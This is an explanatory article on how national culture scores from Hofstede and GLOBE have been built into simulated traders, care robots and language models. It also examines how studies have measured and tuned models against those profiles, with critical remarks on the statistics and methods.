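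Minkov responded by keeping national averages and changing the dimensions. His revised model has two dimensions, a new version of individualism versus collectivism and flexibility versus monumentalism, which replaces long-term orientation. People in monumentalist societies tend to take pride in a strong, unchanging self, while people in flexible societies tend to value humility and adapt to circumstances. Exaly's *Michael Minkov publications by year* lists a 2021 test of this model on nations and the 50 American states, and a 2022 study that uses the two dimensions to explain differences in obesity. Minkov and Kaasa also published scores for 102 countries in 2022.

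A developer who adopted this model would no longer have a target for masculinity or uncertainty avoidance. But researchers disagree about how many dimensions are needed. GLOBE has nine, Minkov has two, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in 2018 that a single factor captures most of the differences between countries. Even models with the same number of dimensions can differ in where they place the axes. Similarly, one person might describe locations in a city by how far north and east they are, and another by how far north-east and south-east, and both would describe the same locations accurately. Kaasa and Minkov asked in 2022 whether rival two-dimensional models of culture differ only in this way. If they do, "individualism" is one of several directions a researcher could have chosen.

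Another of Minkov's 2021 papers argues that economic development and modernisation make national cultures in Africa more homogeneous. If that is right, a national average describes people better in some countries than in others. Gerhart points out that neither Hofstede nor GLOBE reports how much people vary within each country. Users of their scores therefore can't tell in which countries the average describes people better.

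## From the 2000s: virtual characters and robots that start from country scores

While psychologists argued about whether the country scores were reliable, engineers were using them to control simulated traders and animated characters. They later drew on the scores for a robot that talked to older people in care homes.

### Simulated traders

Gert Jan Hofstede, Geert's son, worked with the computer scientists Catholijn Jonker and Tim Verwaart on software agents that trade according to a national culture. *Agent-Based Modeling of Culture's Consequences for Trade* (Verwaart, 2011) collects their papers. The team wanted to explain why groups from different countries played a trading game differently. In the game, 12 to 25 people buy and sell sealed envelopes that stand for goods whose quality only the producer knows. A buyer can trust the seller or pay an agency to check the goods, and sellers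 caught cheating pay a fine.

In the simulation, each country score is divided by 100 and put directly into the agents' rules. One rule sets the probability that a buyer checks a delivery:

(1 − T) × (I + (1 − I) × D)

T is the buyer's trust in the seller, I is the individualism score, and D is social distance, from 0 for a member of the buyer's own group to 1 for a stranger. If T is 0.5, an agent with Denmark's individualism score of 89 checks a member of its own group 45% of the time, while an agent with Malaysia's score of 27 does so 14% of the time. Both check strangers half the time. The rule represents the idea that collectivists avoid showing distrust within their group.

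The team based such rules on Geert Hofstede's books and on interviews with an expert on his model. They first tried to estimate the joint effect of all five dimensions then in use, but this was too complex for both the expert and the modeller, so they wrote rules for one dimension at a time. To combine the rules, they took the strongest effect that raised a parameter and subtracted the strongest that lowered it.

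In one run with two collectivist groups, only one of 185 deals was between members of different groups. This is weak evidence about real collectivists, because the programmers had written the preference for in-group partners into the rules. The simulation also reproduced differences between American and Dutch players, which is better evidence, though it covers only two countries. Culture causes behaviour in such a program by design. Verwaart describes the agents as "iconic for a culture, not specific for any individual", which is reasonable for a research tool that isn't used to advise anyone.

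### Virtual characters with a national body language

The German–Japanese project CUBE-G applied Hofstede's dimensions to body language. *The CUBE-G approach* proposes virtual characters that teach people how to behave in another culture, including whether to shake hands, where to look and how close to stand.

The project combined theory with recordings of real people because an individualism score of 89 can't be converted into a distance in centimetres. A follow-up, *Modeling and Evaluating a Bayesian Network*, does this with a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which the value of one changes the probabilities of others. The researchers chose the variables and links using social-science theory, and learned the probabilities from videos of Germans and Japanese people meeting for the first time. Changing a character's background from German to Japanese then changes how likely the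 character is to make each gesture.

However, the videos cover only two countries, so the dimensions add little information beyond the country labels. Germany and Japan differ in many ways, and the recordings cannot show whether power distance, individualism or something else explains a difference in gestures.

### CARESSES: a first guess that the user can correct

The CARESSES project, which began in January 2017 with European and Japanese partners, programmed a humanoid robot called Pepper to keep older people company and help them with everyday tasks. Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017), in *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, planned for the robot to start with assumptions based on a person's cultural group and then adjust to the individual. Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, called these starting assumptions "educated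 guesses" and explained that without them the robot would need a long and tedious set-up. They added that a robot with only national knowledge would stereotype people, for instance by assuming that all British women have tea at five.

Nursing researchers began by writing imaginary conversations, partly based on Hofstede's dimensions. In one, the robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20. According to the accompanying note, her culture respects hierarchy, so the robot asks whether she would prefer to be called "Kyria Maria" (Kyria means Mrs) instead of assuming so, and she says yes.

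Another conversation is less convincing. Mrs Yamada, also 75, asks for a manual before she tries a video call, and the note points out that Japan is one of the most uncertainty-avoiding countries. But many people her age in any country would want instructions for a device they had never used.

Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care*, turned such scenarios into guidelines. For example, the robot nods from side to side with Indian users and up and down with English ones. Each guideline has a "likeliness", an estimate of the probability that it applies to someone from a given group. Indian users, for instance, are rated highly likely to enjoy Bollywood films. The estimates came from the scenarios, observations of people and published research, not from a formula applied to Hofstede scores.

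The robot stores what it learns about a person separately from its assumptions about the group. If an Indian user shows no interest in films, the software makes that topic less likely to come up again. The database covers Hollywood as well as Bollywood, so that the robot can also talk with an Indian user who likes Clint Eastwood.

Hofstede's scores thus influenced the scenarios but did not control the robot directly. Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022), in *Diversity-aware social robots meet people*, later called his model "insufficient" for culturally competent behaviour. They argued that a few numbers cannot capture what an Italian or an Indian imagines when they hear the word "wedding".

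### The trial in care homes

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the robot in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. The 33 residents who completed the trial were aged 65 to 98. Fifteen identified primarily with English culture, 15 with Indian culture and three with Japanese culture. Cultural identity was a better starting point than nationality or place of residence, since the Indian participants lived in England.

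The researchers randomly assigned 12 residents to the culturally adapted robot, 11 to a control robot and 10 to their usual care. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks and did not know which version they had.

The adapted robot started with information about the resident's culture, so it might wave to an English resident and bring up football. The control robot had a smaller, generic database, so it might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo wrestling. Both adjusted to individual answers in the second week, but only the adapted robot generalised from them. If an English resident liked sumo, it would infer that they might like other parts of Japanese culture too.

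| Average score, before → after | Adapted robot | Control robot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Loneliness (8–32, higher is lonelier) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's perceived cultural competence (0–28), after one week → after two | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

Emotional wellbeing differed significantly between residents with the adapted robot and those receiving usual care (p = 0.019). Most of the gap came from a 15-point fall among residents without a robot, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been disappointed not to get one. Emotional wellbeing was also the only one of the 12 outcomes in that comparison to differ significantly. If 12 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 46%. Changes in loneliness were not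 significant.

Comparing the two robots tests whether cultural knowledge helped. Differences in overall mental health and in how much emotional problems limited daily activities fell just short of statistical significance. After two weeks, residents rated the adapted robot only 1.2 points higher than the control robot for cultural competence, a small difference given the size of the groups and the spread of the ratings. The control robot's rating also rose slightly more during the second week, by 1.8 points compared with 1.6 for the adapted robot.

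The trial therefore gives some support for offering residents a robot, but little for giving the robot a national starting point. Even if the adapted robot had clearly done better, the result would have been hard to interpret, because besides starting with the right culture, it had a larger database and generalised from answers.

### "Don't Box Me In": country scores in conversation

In *Don't Box Me In*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar design to language models. Their system, DyCAC, uses a series of prompts to guide an existing model without retraining it. They object to systems that give each user one fixed culture, and they treat Hofstede's six scores as "soft style indicators" that can change during a conversation.

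At each turn, a language model selects several countries that seem to fit the speaker. For each country, it estimates how likely the speaker is to be from there and how natural the latest remark would be for someone from there. The software multiplies the two estimates and scales the products into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the estimates are 0.6 and 0.5 for Denmark, and 0.2 and 0.5 for Malaysia. The products are 0.3 and 0.1, so Denmark gets a weight of 0.75 and Malaysia 0.25. The combined power distance is 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 100 = 38.5. DyCAC then blends this with a direct estimate of the speaker's style. If that estimate is 30 and counts for half, the final score is 34.25.

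The model is told to speak as an equal if the score is below 35, and to be polite but not stiff if it is from 35 to 65. If the score is higher, the model is told to show respect for hierarchy and make suggestions instead of giving commands. In this example, the direct estimate moves the speaker from the middle category to the lowest.

Mixing country scores avoids assigning someone to a single country, but the result can still mislead. The mixed score of 38.5 is almost identical to the Netherlands' 38, yet someone who grew up between Copenhagen and Kuala Lumpur may speak bluntly to friends and deferentially to an uncle, and may not sound like an average Dutch person with either. Updating the score at each turn of the conversation could capture some of that switching.

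Dai and colleagues tested DyCAC on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which language models play characters with social goals, such as reaching a deal without damaging a relationship. GPT-4o graded the conversations. DyCAC raised the overall score from 3.56 to 3.80 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and from 3.67 to 3.82 for Gemma4-26B. The best competing methods scored 3.75 and 3.72, respectively. Without its cultural component, DyCAC scored 3.61 with the smaller model.

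On CEDAR, a benchmark of emotional responses in seven languages, the researchers also compared the mixture with a version that used only the best-fitting country. The table gives average scores.

| Model and type of question | Unaided model | Single country | DyCAC's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, text only | 31.40 | 41.15 | 41.90 |
| Gemma3-12B, text and image | 29.99 | 34.99 | 37.55 |
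| Qwen3.5-35B, text only | 37.12 | 40.77 | 41.82 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, text and image | 31.50 | 36.88 | 37.41 |

The mixture did better than the single-country version every time, but this gain was much smaller than the single-country version's gain over the unaided model. Some of the mixture's advantage may come from the direct style estimate, which the single-country version lacked.

The country profiles probably do not track culture at all. In 70.4% of the SOTOPIA conversations, the top-ranked country changed more than twice, which fits shifts in tone and tactics better than a speaker's background. In one example, a character facing a prisoner's dilemma stresses that "one goes free", and DyCAC shifts towards the profile of the United States. The evaluation lacks a version that keeps the direct style estimate but drops the countries, so it is unclear whether Hofstede's scores add anything to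 an instruction such as "match the other person's tone".

DyCAC's prompts are also in tension with its aims. Dai and colleagues prompt the model for the speaker's most likely "countries or regions of cultural origin", and the direct estimate gives an individual scores on dimensions that describe only countries. They acknowledge that the framework captures broad national differences and misses subcultures.

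### How quickly the country average should give way

If a system starts from a country average, how much should it learn about a person before relying mainly on that person's behaviour?

Suppose a care robot has to estimate how formally a resident likes to be addressed, and that single observations of this preference have a variance of 1 worldwide. Country explains 4.2% of that variance, the share Hofstede found in the IBM answers. The remaining 0.958 lies within countries. Assume that half of this, 0.479, reflects lasting differences between people, and the other half is noise, because the same resident may prefer more formality on one day than on another.

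The country average and a single observation of a resident then each estimate the resident's lasting preference with a typical squared error of 0.479. The standard way to combine such estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error, so the two count equally. After two observations, the resident's own behaviour has two-thirds of the weight, and after nine it has 90%.

If only a fifth of the variation within countries is lasting, single observations are much noisier. The squared errors are 0.192 for the country average and 0.766 for one observation, so four observations match the country average and five outweigh it.

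The share explained by country affects how much the robot gains by starting from the country average instead of the world average. The table compares that gain with the gain from observing the resident once. The 20% rows use an assumption chosen to favor country scores.

| Variance explained by country | Lasting share of variation within countries | Error removed by knowing the country | Error removed by one observation | Observations needed to outweigh the country average |
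|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | Half | 8% | 52% | 2 |
| 4.2% | One-fifth | 18% | 23% | 5 |
| 20% | Half | 33% | 60% | 2 |
| 20% | One-fifth | 56% | 36% | 5 |

In every row except the last, one observation is more useful than knowing the country. A direct question such as "What would you like me to call you?" should work even better, because the answer is less noisy than a guess from behaviour.

The calculation applies to values and preferences that vary widely within countries. Nationality can be far more informative about languages, festivals and greetings. Knowing that a resident is a Hindu from India gives good reason to expect that she has heard of Diwali, but much less reason to expect that she likes deference. CARESSES relied heavily on knowledge of customs such as festivals and greetings, which Hofstede's scores do not contain.

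### Whether correction answers the charge of essentialism

Recchiuto and Sgorbissa defend the first guess by arguing that its probabilities leave room for people to differ from their group. This does avoid claiming that everyone in a culture is alike. The probabilities can also change over time, so the model need not treat cultures as fixed, as long as someone keeps the database up to date. And predicting whether someone likes Bollywood doesn't require any belief about what causes people to like it.

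The boundaries between cultures are harder to remove. CARESSES let residents name their own culture, but its software stored cultures as separate packages, so one English resident's taste for sumo could prompt guesses about other Japanese things. DyCAC lets several countries overlap but infers them from a person's speech without asking. The person may never learn that the model has placed them partly in Malaysia, and so may have no chance to object.

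A robot's first guess also affects the evidence that could correct it. A robot that asks Indian residents about Bollywood and English residents about book clubs will learn a lot about those subjects but may never discover that an Indian resident loves bridge. Some people will also be too polite to correct a wrong guess. In another of the CARESSES scripts, the robot calls an older Indian woman by her first name, notices that she looks annoyed and apologises. If she had hidden her annoyance, the robot would have kept making the mistake. The people who have to correct the system are mainly those who differ from their group's average, the same people critics of essentialism worry about.

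How much this matters depends on how much harm the first mistake does. A resident who gets a bow instead of a wave is barely harmed, and the robot has two weeks to improve. The junior engineer may ask a chatbot only once whether to correct the manager. If the chatbot starts from Malaysia's power distance score and advises silence, it may have no chance to revise that guess.

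## From 2022: language models are measured on Hofstede and GLOBE dimensions

The designers of simulated traders and care robots fed country scores into their systems. Researchers studying language models instead gave the model a questionnaire and computed its scores from the answers.

In 2022 Arora and colleagues made an early attempt to test language models with Hofstede's survey, by having two multilingual models, BERT and XLM, fill in missing words. In 2023 Cao and colleagues used the survey to check ChatGPT's alignment with American values in several languages. Masoud and colleagues, who cite both studies, released their Cultural Alignment Test the same year and published it in 2025.

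### How a model fills in the questionnaire

VSM 2013 includes questions about whether respondents are happy and how healthy they feel, and a chatbot may reply that it has no feelings. To get usable answers, Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, asked about "the average person" instead and told the model to reply only with a number from 1 to 5. This changes what the survey measures, because the model predicts other people's answers instead of giving its own.

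Luther and Brown told each model, "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question", and asked every question 50 times to stand in for 50 Japanese respondents. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to the maximum so that the answers would vary as they do among people. To measure a model's default values, they used the same instruction without a country.

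The researchers then average the answers to each question and apply Hofstede's formulas. Uncertainty avoidance (UAI), for example, is:

UAI = 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C

Question 18 asks about health, from 1 (very good) to 5 (very poor), and question 15 asks how often people feel nervous, from 1 (always) to 5 (never). Question 21 asks whether a manager can be good without having a precise answer to every question, and question 24 asks whether employees should keep to company rules even when breaking them would help the company. Suppose a model averages 2 on questions 18 and 21, and 3 on questions 15 and 24. With Luther and Brown's constant of 86.65, its score is −40 − 25 + 86.65 = 21.65. If the model had rated the average person's health as "fair" (3) instead of "good" (2), its score would be 61.65. That one-step change adds 40 points, almost as much as the 46-point difference between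 the published scores of the United States and Japan.

Finally, the researchers subtract a country's published score from the model's score on each dimension, ignore the minus signs and add up the six differences. Luther and Brown call an average difference of up to 15 points per dimension strong alignment, and 15 to 20 points soft alignment.

### Early tests with three countries and with advice

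Masoud and colleagues used Kendall's tau to check whether each model put the United States, China and the Arab countries in the right order. Tau is 1 if every pair of countries is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. They did not calculate distances, partly because they lacked Hofstede's constants.

When the models answered as a person from each country, GPT-4 averaged 0.11 across the dimensions, GPT-3.5 −0.39 and Llama 2 −0.73. With only three countries, a model that ordered them at random on six dimensions would usually average between −0.5 and 0.5, so only Llama 2's result is clearly different from guessing, and it is worse. GPT-4 misplaced the United States on all six dimensions but China on only two.

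Training in another language also changed some answers. A version of Llama 2 tuned on Chinese conversations gave the answer "very proud" for every nationality when asked about national pride. The English version gave "not very proud" for Americans and no answer for the others.

In 2024 Kharchenko and colleagues tested the advice models give instead of their survey answers. They wrote questions on five of Hofstede's dimensions and had models advise people from 36 countries, partly in those countries' languages. According to Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, the models could tell opposing values apart but did not apply them consistently in their advice, even when the prompt named the country. A model might therefore correctly report that Malaysians accept hierarchy and still give a Malaysian junior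 engineer the same advice as anyone else. The Culture Factor ran its own informal test in 2024, with 42 questions and national personas, and also found that the models' answers were substantially inconsistent with the expected profiles.

### Eight models and six countries

In a much larger study, Luther and Brown asked eight models the 24 questions under seven instructions, one for each of six countries and one that named no country, and collected 67,200 answers. The table shows which country each model was closest to when the instruction named none, and each model's total distance from all six countries before and after cultural prompting.

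| Model | Closest country by default (distance) | Total distance, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States (52) | 1,037 → 792 | −24% |
| GPT-5 | United States (87) | 1,174 → 1,006 | −14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States (98) | 1,215 → 1,050 | −14% |
| GPT-4.1 | United States (108) | 1,015 → 978 | −4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States (114) | 1,011 → 896 | −11% |
| Llama 3.1 | Iran (68) | 699 → 962 | +38% |
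| GPT-4 | Iran (89) | 710 → 668 | −6% |
| Mistral Large | Japan (179) | 1,234 → 931 | −25% |

The percentages are relative to the distance before prompting, but Luther and Brown divide by the distance afterwards, which makes Llama's increase 27%. Five of the eight models were closest to the United States by default, including both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Cultural prompting helped seven models, but not by much. Across all models and countries, the average gap fell from 28 points per dimension to 25. The results also varied by country:

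| Country named in the instruction | Total distance of the eight models, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,276 → 991 | −22% |
| Japan | 1,675 → 1,355 | −19% |
| China | 1,677 → 1,388 | −17% |
| United States | 1,028 → 892 | −13% |
| Iran | 1,129 → 1,169 | +4% |
| France | 1,310 → 1,489 | +14% |

When told to answer as French people, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average. Luther and Brown conclude that the models treat American culture as the dominant one in the West.

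Their companion paper, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), compares cultural prompting with changing the prompt's language. It tests six models against the United States and China, with 20 runs per condition. Asking in Chinese instead of English reduced the models' total distance from China by 15%. Asking in English but telling the model to answer as a Chinese person reduced it by 30%, and combining that instruction with Chinese reduced it by 22%. DeepSeek's two models stayed closer to the United States than to China in every condition.

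### What depends on the constant

The distances depend on the constants in Hofstede's formulas. Luther and Brown chose these constants so that the middle of the models' own range was 50 on each dimension, without using a matched human sample. That range depends on which models and instructions a study includes, so the same rule can give different constants. The companion paper applied the rule to a different set of models and runs. DeepSeek-V3's distance from the United States was 69 instead of 98, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was 76 instead of 52, so DeepSeek-V3 became the closer of the two. The different constants and the smaller number of runs may each explain part of the change.

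One way to test the main result is to choose constants that make the models' average score under the six country instructions equal the six countries' average published score. With these constants, the same five models are still closest to the United States, and all eight "French" models are still closer to the United States than to France. But Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 are now closest to France by default, not Iran. The tendency toward the United States therefore looks fairly robust, but the closeness to Iran may result from the choice of constants.

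The published scores can also change. Luther and Brown's distances imply that they used an individualism score of 91 for the United States. The Culture Factor has since lowered that score, explaining that the original may have been too high because IBM's American sample was mostly white. If the score were 30 points lower, DeepSeek-V3.1's distance from the United States would rise from 52 to 82 without any change in its answers.

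The constant cancels out when researchers compare the same model under two instructions. This comparison is also the closest to Hofstede's rule, since only the country differs. The next table shows the results of that test on Luther and Brown's scores, with ties counted as failures.

| Published difference | Models that reproduced its direction |
|---|---|
| Power distance: China 40 points above the United States | 7 of 8 |
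| Power distance: France 28 above the United States | 2 of 8 |
| Individualism: United States 71 above China | 7 of 8 |
| Masculinity: Japan 33 above the United States | 2 of 8 |
| Uncertainty avoidance: Japan 46 above the United States | 8 of 8 |
| Long-term orientation: China 62 above the United States | 4 of 8 |
| Indulgence: United States 44 above China | 8 of 8 |

The models did well on differences that fit a familiar contrast between East and West, except on long-term orientation. They failed to reproduce Hofstede's findings that France is more hierarchical than the United States and that Japan scores very high on masculinity. Some models also exaggerated differences between countries. GPT-5 scored 10 on power distance when answering as an American and 88 when answering as a Chinese person, a gap almost twice as large as the published one.

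The high temperature did not always produce varied respondents either. Llama 3.1's six default scores are exactly what 50 identical sets of answers would give. If the answers were identical, the sample of 50 contains no more information than a single respondent.

### How far people would be from their own country

Even with perfect constants, VSM 2013 would still have weak reliability. Gerlach and Eriksson found that new country scores from human respondents correlated only weakly with the published ones.

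These correlations can be turned into distances if we assume that the new and published scores both follow a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Correlation between new and published scores | Average difference per country |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 23 points |
| 0.17 (power distance) | 21 points |
| 0.28 (indulgence) | 19 points |
| 0.90 (a very good questionnaire) | 7 points |

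By Luther and Brown's standard, real people would thus have at best a soft alignment with their own country. On power distance, their scores would be only about two points closer to their country's score than random numbers would be. DeepSeek-V3.1 differs from the published American profile by an average of 9 points per dimension, which is probably a closer match than a new sample of Americans would produce.

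A small distance is therefore evidence that a model's answers reproduce a published profile, which it may have learned about in training, but not that the model answers as people in that country do now. Distances are more useful for checking whether an instruction moves a model in the intended direction, provided the answers are stable enough to compare. Kharchenko and colleagues' results suggest that distances are weak evidence of the kind of advice a model gives.

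### LLM-GLOBE: from ticking boxes to writing answers

Karinshak and colleagues tested models with closed and open questions. For the closed questions, they took 75 items from GLOBE's survey and asked the model to answer each from 1 to 7 in 489 roles, such as a middle manager at a certain type of company. For the open questions, the model had to make a decision in a short scenario and explain it in under 100 words. Each of the nine dimensions had 100 scenarios, ten written by people and 90 by GPT-4.

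The two methods gave very different results. On gender egalitarianism, for example, the American models averaged 3.8 on the closed questions and 6.8 on the open ones. One Chinese model, GLM-4, scored above 5 on every dimension in the closed test, which suggests a bias toward high numbers. Karinshak and colleagues consider the open answers more trustworthy.

Scoring may explain part of the difference. The researchers write that the closed answers need no further processing, but on many questions in GLOBE's questionnaire, including every societal question on performance orientation, 1 is the high end of the scale. If they did not reverse those answers, the American models' score of 2.3 for performance orientation should be about 5.7, close to the human score of 6.1.

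Karinshak and colleagues had four LLM judges score the open answers using a rubric for each dimension. A score of 1 meant that the answer strongly favoured the low end of the dimension, and 7 the high end. The researchers then had people rate 216 answers and used 144 of these ratings to weight the judges. On the other 72, the combined score differed from the human rating by 0.64 points on average.

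Two of the four judges in the jury, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, determined its scores almost entirely. Their weights were 0.62 and 0.43, while the two Chinese judges, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b, received −0.02 and 0.01. The formula also subtracts 0.37 from the score of every answer in Chinese. That correction may be right, since it comes from human ratings, but it is larger than some of the differences between the American and Chinese models. Without it, the Chinese models would have scored higher on performance orientation than the American ones, not lower.

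| Dimension, open questions | American models | American managers | Chinese models | Chinese managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | 4.53 | 6.14 | 4.37 | 5.67 |
| Power distance | 2.45 | 2.85 | 2.53 | 3.10 |
| Institutional collectivism | 4.59 | 4.17 | 4.84 | 4.56 |
| In-group collectivism | 4.51 | 5.77 | 5.10 | 5.09 |
| Gender egalitarianism | 6.83 | 5.06 | 6.23 | 3.68 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 4.47 | 4.00 | 4.48 | 5.28 |
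| Assertiveness | 4.29 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 5.44 |
| Future orientation | 6.20 | 5.31 | 5.54 | 4.73 |
| Humane orientation | 6.29 | 5.53 | 5.27 | 5.32 |

The two groups of models differed significantly on every dimension except power distance and uncertainty avoidance. Even so, the Chinese models scored closer to GLOBE's American managers than to its Chinese managers. Their differences across the nine dimensions add up to 6.0 points from the American managers and 7.9 from the Chinese managers.

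Karinshak and colleagues do not say whether their human scores are GLOBE's practices scores or its values scores, but the power distance figures show that they are values scores. The American 2.85 is GLOBE's values score; the practices score is 4.88. The Chinese 3.10 must also be a values score, because no society scored below 3.89 on practices. Yet the sample question they print from the closed test, on whether an organisation stresses orderliness, uses GLOBE's practices wording. At least part of that test therefore compares a model's description of how things are with managers' views of how things should be. The Chinese models' closed-test score of 4.70 for power distance could be a reasonable description of Chinese workplaces, even though it is far from the human score of 3.10.

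One of the open scenarios closely resembles the junior engineer's problem. A new employee notices an issue in a senior leader's presentation and must decide whether to mention it. GPT-4 would raise it respectfully and consider doing so in private. Ernie 4.0 would wait for a suitable moment and phrase the point as a question, to give the leader "face". Karinshak and colleagues treat both answers as signs of low power distance because the employee speaks up. But a chatbot that followed Malaysia's power distance score of 100 might also recommend waiting, speaking privately and asking a question, so the dimension doesn't determine whether to classify an answer by the decision to speak up or by the way the employee does it.

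### CCD-Bench: choosing among ten regions

In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) made models choose directly between cultures. They collected 2,182 everyday dilemmas about subjects such as work, family and education. An OpenAI model wrote ten answers to each dilemma, one for each regional cluster into which GLOBE groups its 62 societies. The answers did not name the regions, and reviewers checked that each was reasonable for its region and distinct from the others. The researchers also rotated the order of the answers because models tend to favour the first option slightly.

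If the 17 models had no preference, each region would receive about 10% of the choices.

| Region | Average share of choices |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo | 11.3% |
| Latin Europe, Latin America, Southern Asia and Confucian Asia | 8.3% each, on average |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The Nordic answer was also the most common in all seven subject areas, and its share was largest in family matters (23.9%). Models from the same developer made similar choices, but models from the same country did not necessarily. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, for instance, fell into different groups.

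The models also had to explain their choices. About 88% of the explanations referred to at least two of GLOBE's dimensions, but the same few dimensions kept recurring. The most common pair was future orientation and performance orientation, which amounts to recommending long-term planning to achieve goals. Assertiveness and gender egalitarianism each appeared in about 5% of explanations.

Rahman and Salam see a Western-centred worldview in these results. The consistency across 17 models is impressive, but the benchmark has no human comparison, so it cannot show which of the ten answers people in Cairo or Warsaw would choose. Many of them might also prefer the Nordic one. The managers GLOBE surveyed wanted less power distance in every society, and the GLOBE Project calls the dimension universally undesirable. The models' answers may therefore reflect what people in most regions say they want,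 rather than a specifically Scandinavian preference.

The wording of the answers is another possible cause, because one model wrote them all and may have written better advice for some regions than for others. Having local people write the answers would help separate a preference for Nordic values from a preference for well-written advice. Testing in other languages would also help, since Rahman and Salam used only English.

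### Debate statements

In February 2026 Negru and colleagues tried to do without survey questions. They collected 1,534 debate topics from Kialo, a website where users argue for and against claims, and kept those with at least three votes. They then used GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, in English and in Chinese, to select the statements relevant to Hofstede's dimensions, which left 281. The models also scored agreement with each statement from −2 for the low end of a dimension to +2 for the high end. For example, agreeing that governments should aim for 100% renewable energy scores +2 for long-term orientation.

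Four people checked a sample of 56 statements and accepted about 95% of the models' decisions on relevance. They disagreed more about the scores, by more than a point on average for power distance, individualism and masculinity. Some of the links between statements and dimensions are debatable. Negru and colleagues treat support for a ban on unpaid internships as a sign of low power distance, but someone might oppose the ban because they distrust regulation, not because they accept hierarchy.

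Negru and colleagues then asked the same four models whether they agreed with the statements, using English for the American models and Chinese for the Chinese models. They report that the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions. They conclude that language models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed.

This appears to contradict Luther and Brown, who found DeepSeek's models closest to the United States. But Negru and colleagues' main comparison includes only statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, which makes the groups look further apart than they are. They also publish each model's average over all relevant statements. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, these averages differ by less than 2 points between the two groups on power distance, where the published human scores for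 the United States and China differ by 40. The largest gap on any dimension is about 6 points, for long-term orientation, and is based on only 24 statements.

On average, the Chinese models also differ from each other. Qwen's answers resemble China's profile fairly well, while DeepSeek's score low on power distance and masculinity. Negru and colleagues suggest that both results could reflect real strands of Chinese culture, with Qwen closer to Confucian respect for authority and DeepSeek closer to socialist equality. They also offer a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind. The first explanation would make it hard for any Chinese model to fail the test, because both high and low scores would count as Chinese.

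## From 2024: language models are trained towards national profiles

Since 2024, several teams have trained language models to reduce their measured distance from a national profile. Some trained models on other surveys and used Hofstede's or GLOBE's scores only to check the result. One team trained directly on the distance to Hofstede's scores, but a model trained directly on a test can pass it without changing in any other way.

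### CulturePark: opinions from simulated conversations

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) generates training data for cultures that English-language text covers poorly. It uses conversations in which GPT-3.5 plays both sides, rather than interviews with people. An American character called Lily discusses a survey question with a character from another culture, such as Abdul, who is Arab. The 4,100 opening questions came from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. One asked whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life.

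The prompts gave Abdul his culture's survey answer and told him to keep to it. GPT-4 then extracted his opinions, and the software discarded irrelevant ones and rewrote any that contradicted that answer. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 41,000 examples and used them to tune a separate version of GPT-3.5 for each of eight cultures.

This procedure removes disagreement. Even if many Arab respondents cared little about making their parents proud, Abdul would always care a lot, and the model would learn statements such as "The Arabian equates their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success".

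In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem when they built models of eight countries to negotiate with one another. They divided their training examples in proportion to the survey answers. If 70% of Thai respondents chose one answer and the team wanted ten examples, seven would support that answer and three would support others.

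Li and colleagues tested their models on the 24 culture questions of VSM 2013, which they had not used as opening questions. They measured the Euclidean distance between the models' scores and Hofstede's, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps on the six dimensions. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones with the same total. Six gaps of 10 points give a distance of 24.5, while a single gap of 60 points gives a distance of 60.

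The tuned models came closer to Hofstede's profiles than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did, though as in other studies, the distances depend on the constants the researchers chose. It is also unclear what some of the profiles represent, because the team defined cultures by language. The Spanish model, for instance, represents Argentina, Mexico and other parts of Latin America, which Hofstede scores as separate countries.

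Li and colleagues also used VSM 2013 to test what people had learned. Twenty-four participants studied a foreign culture by chatting with either a tuned model or GPT-4, then answered the questionnaire. Answers from those who used a tuned model were closer to Hofstede's scores, with an average distance of 176, compared with 216 for those who used GPT-4.

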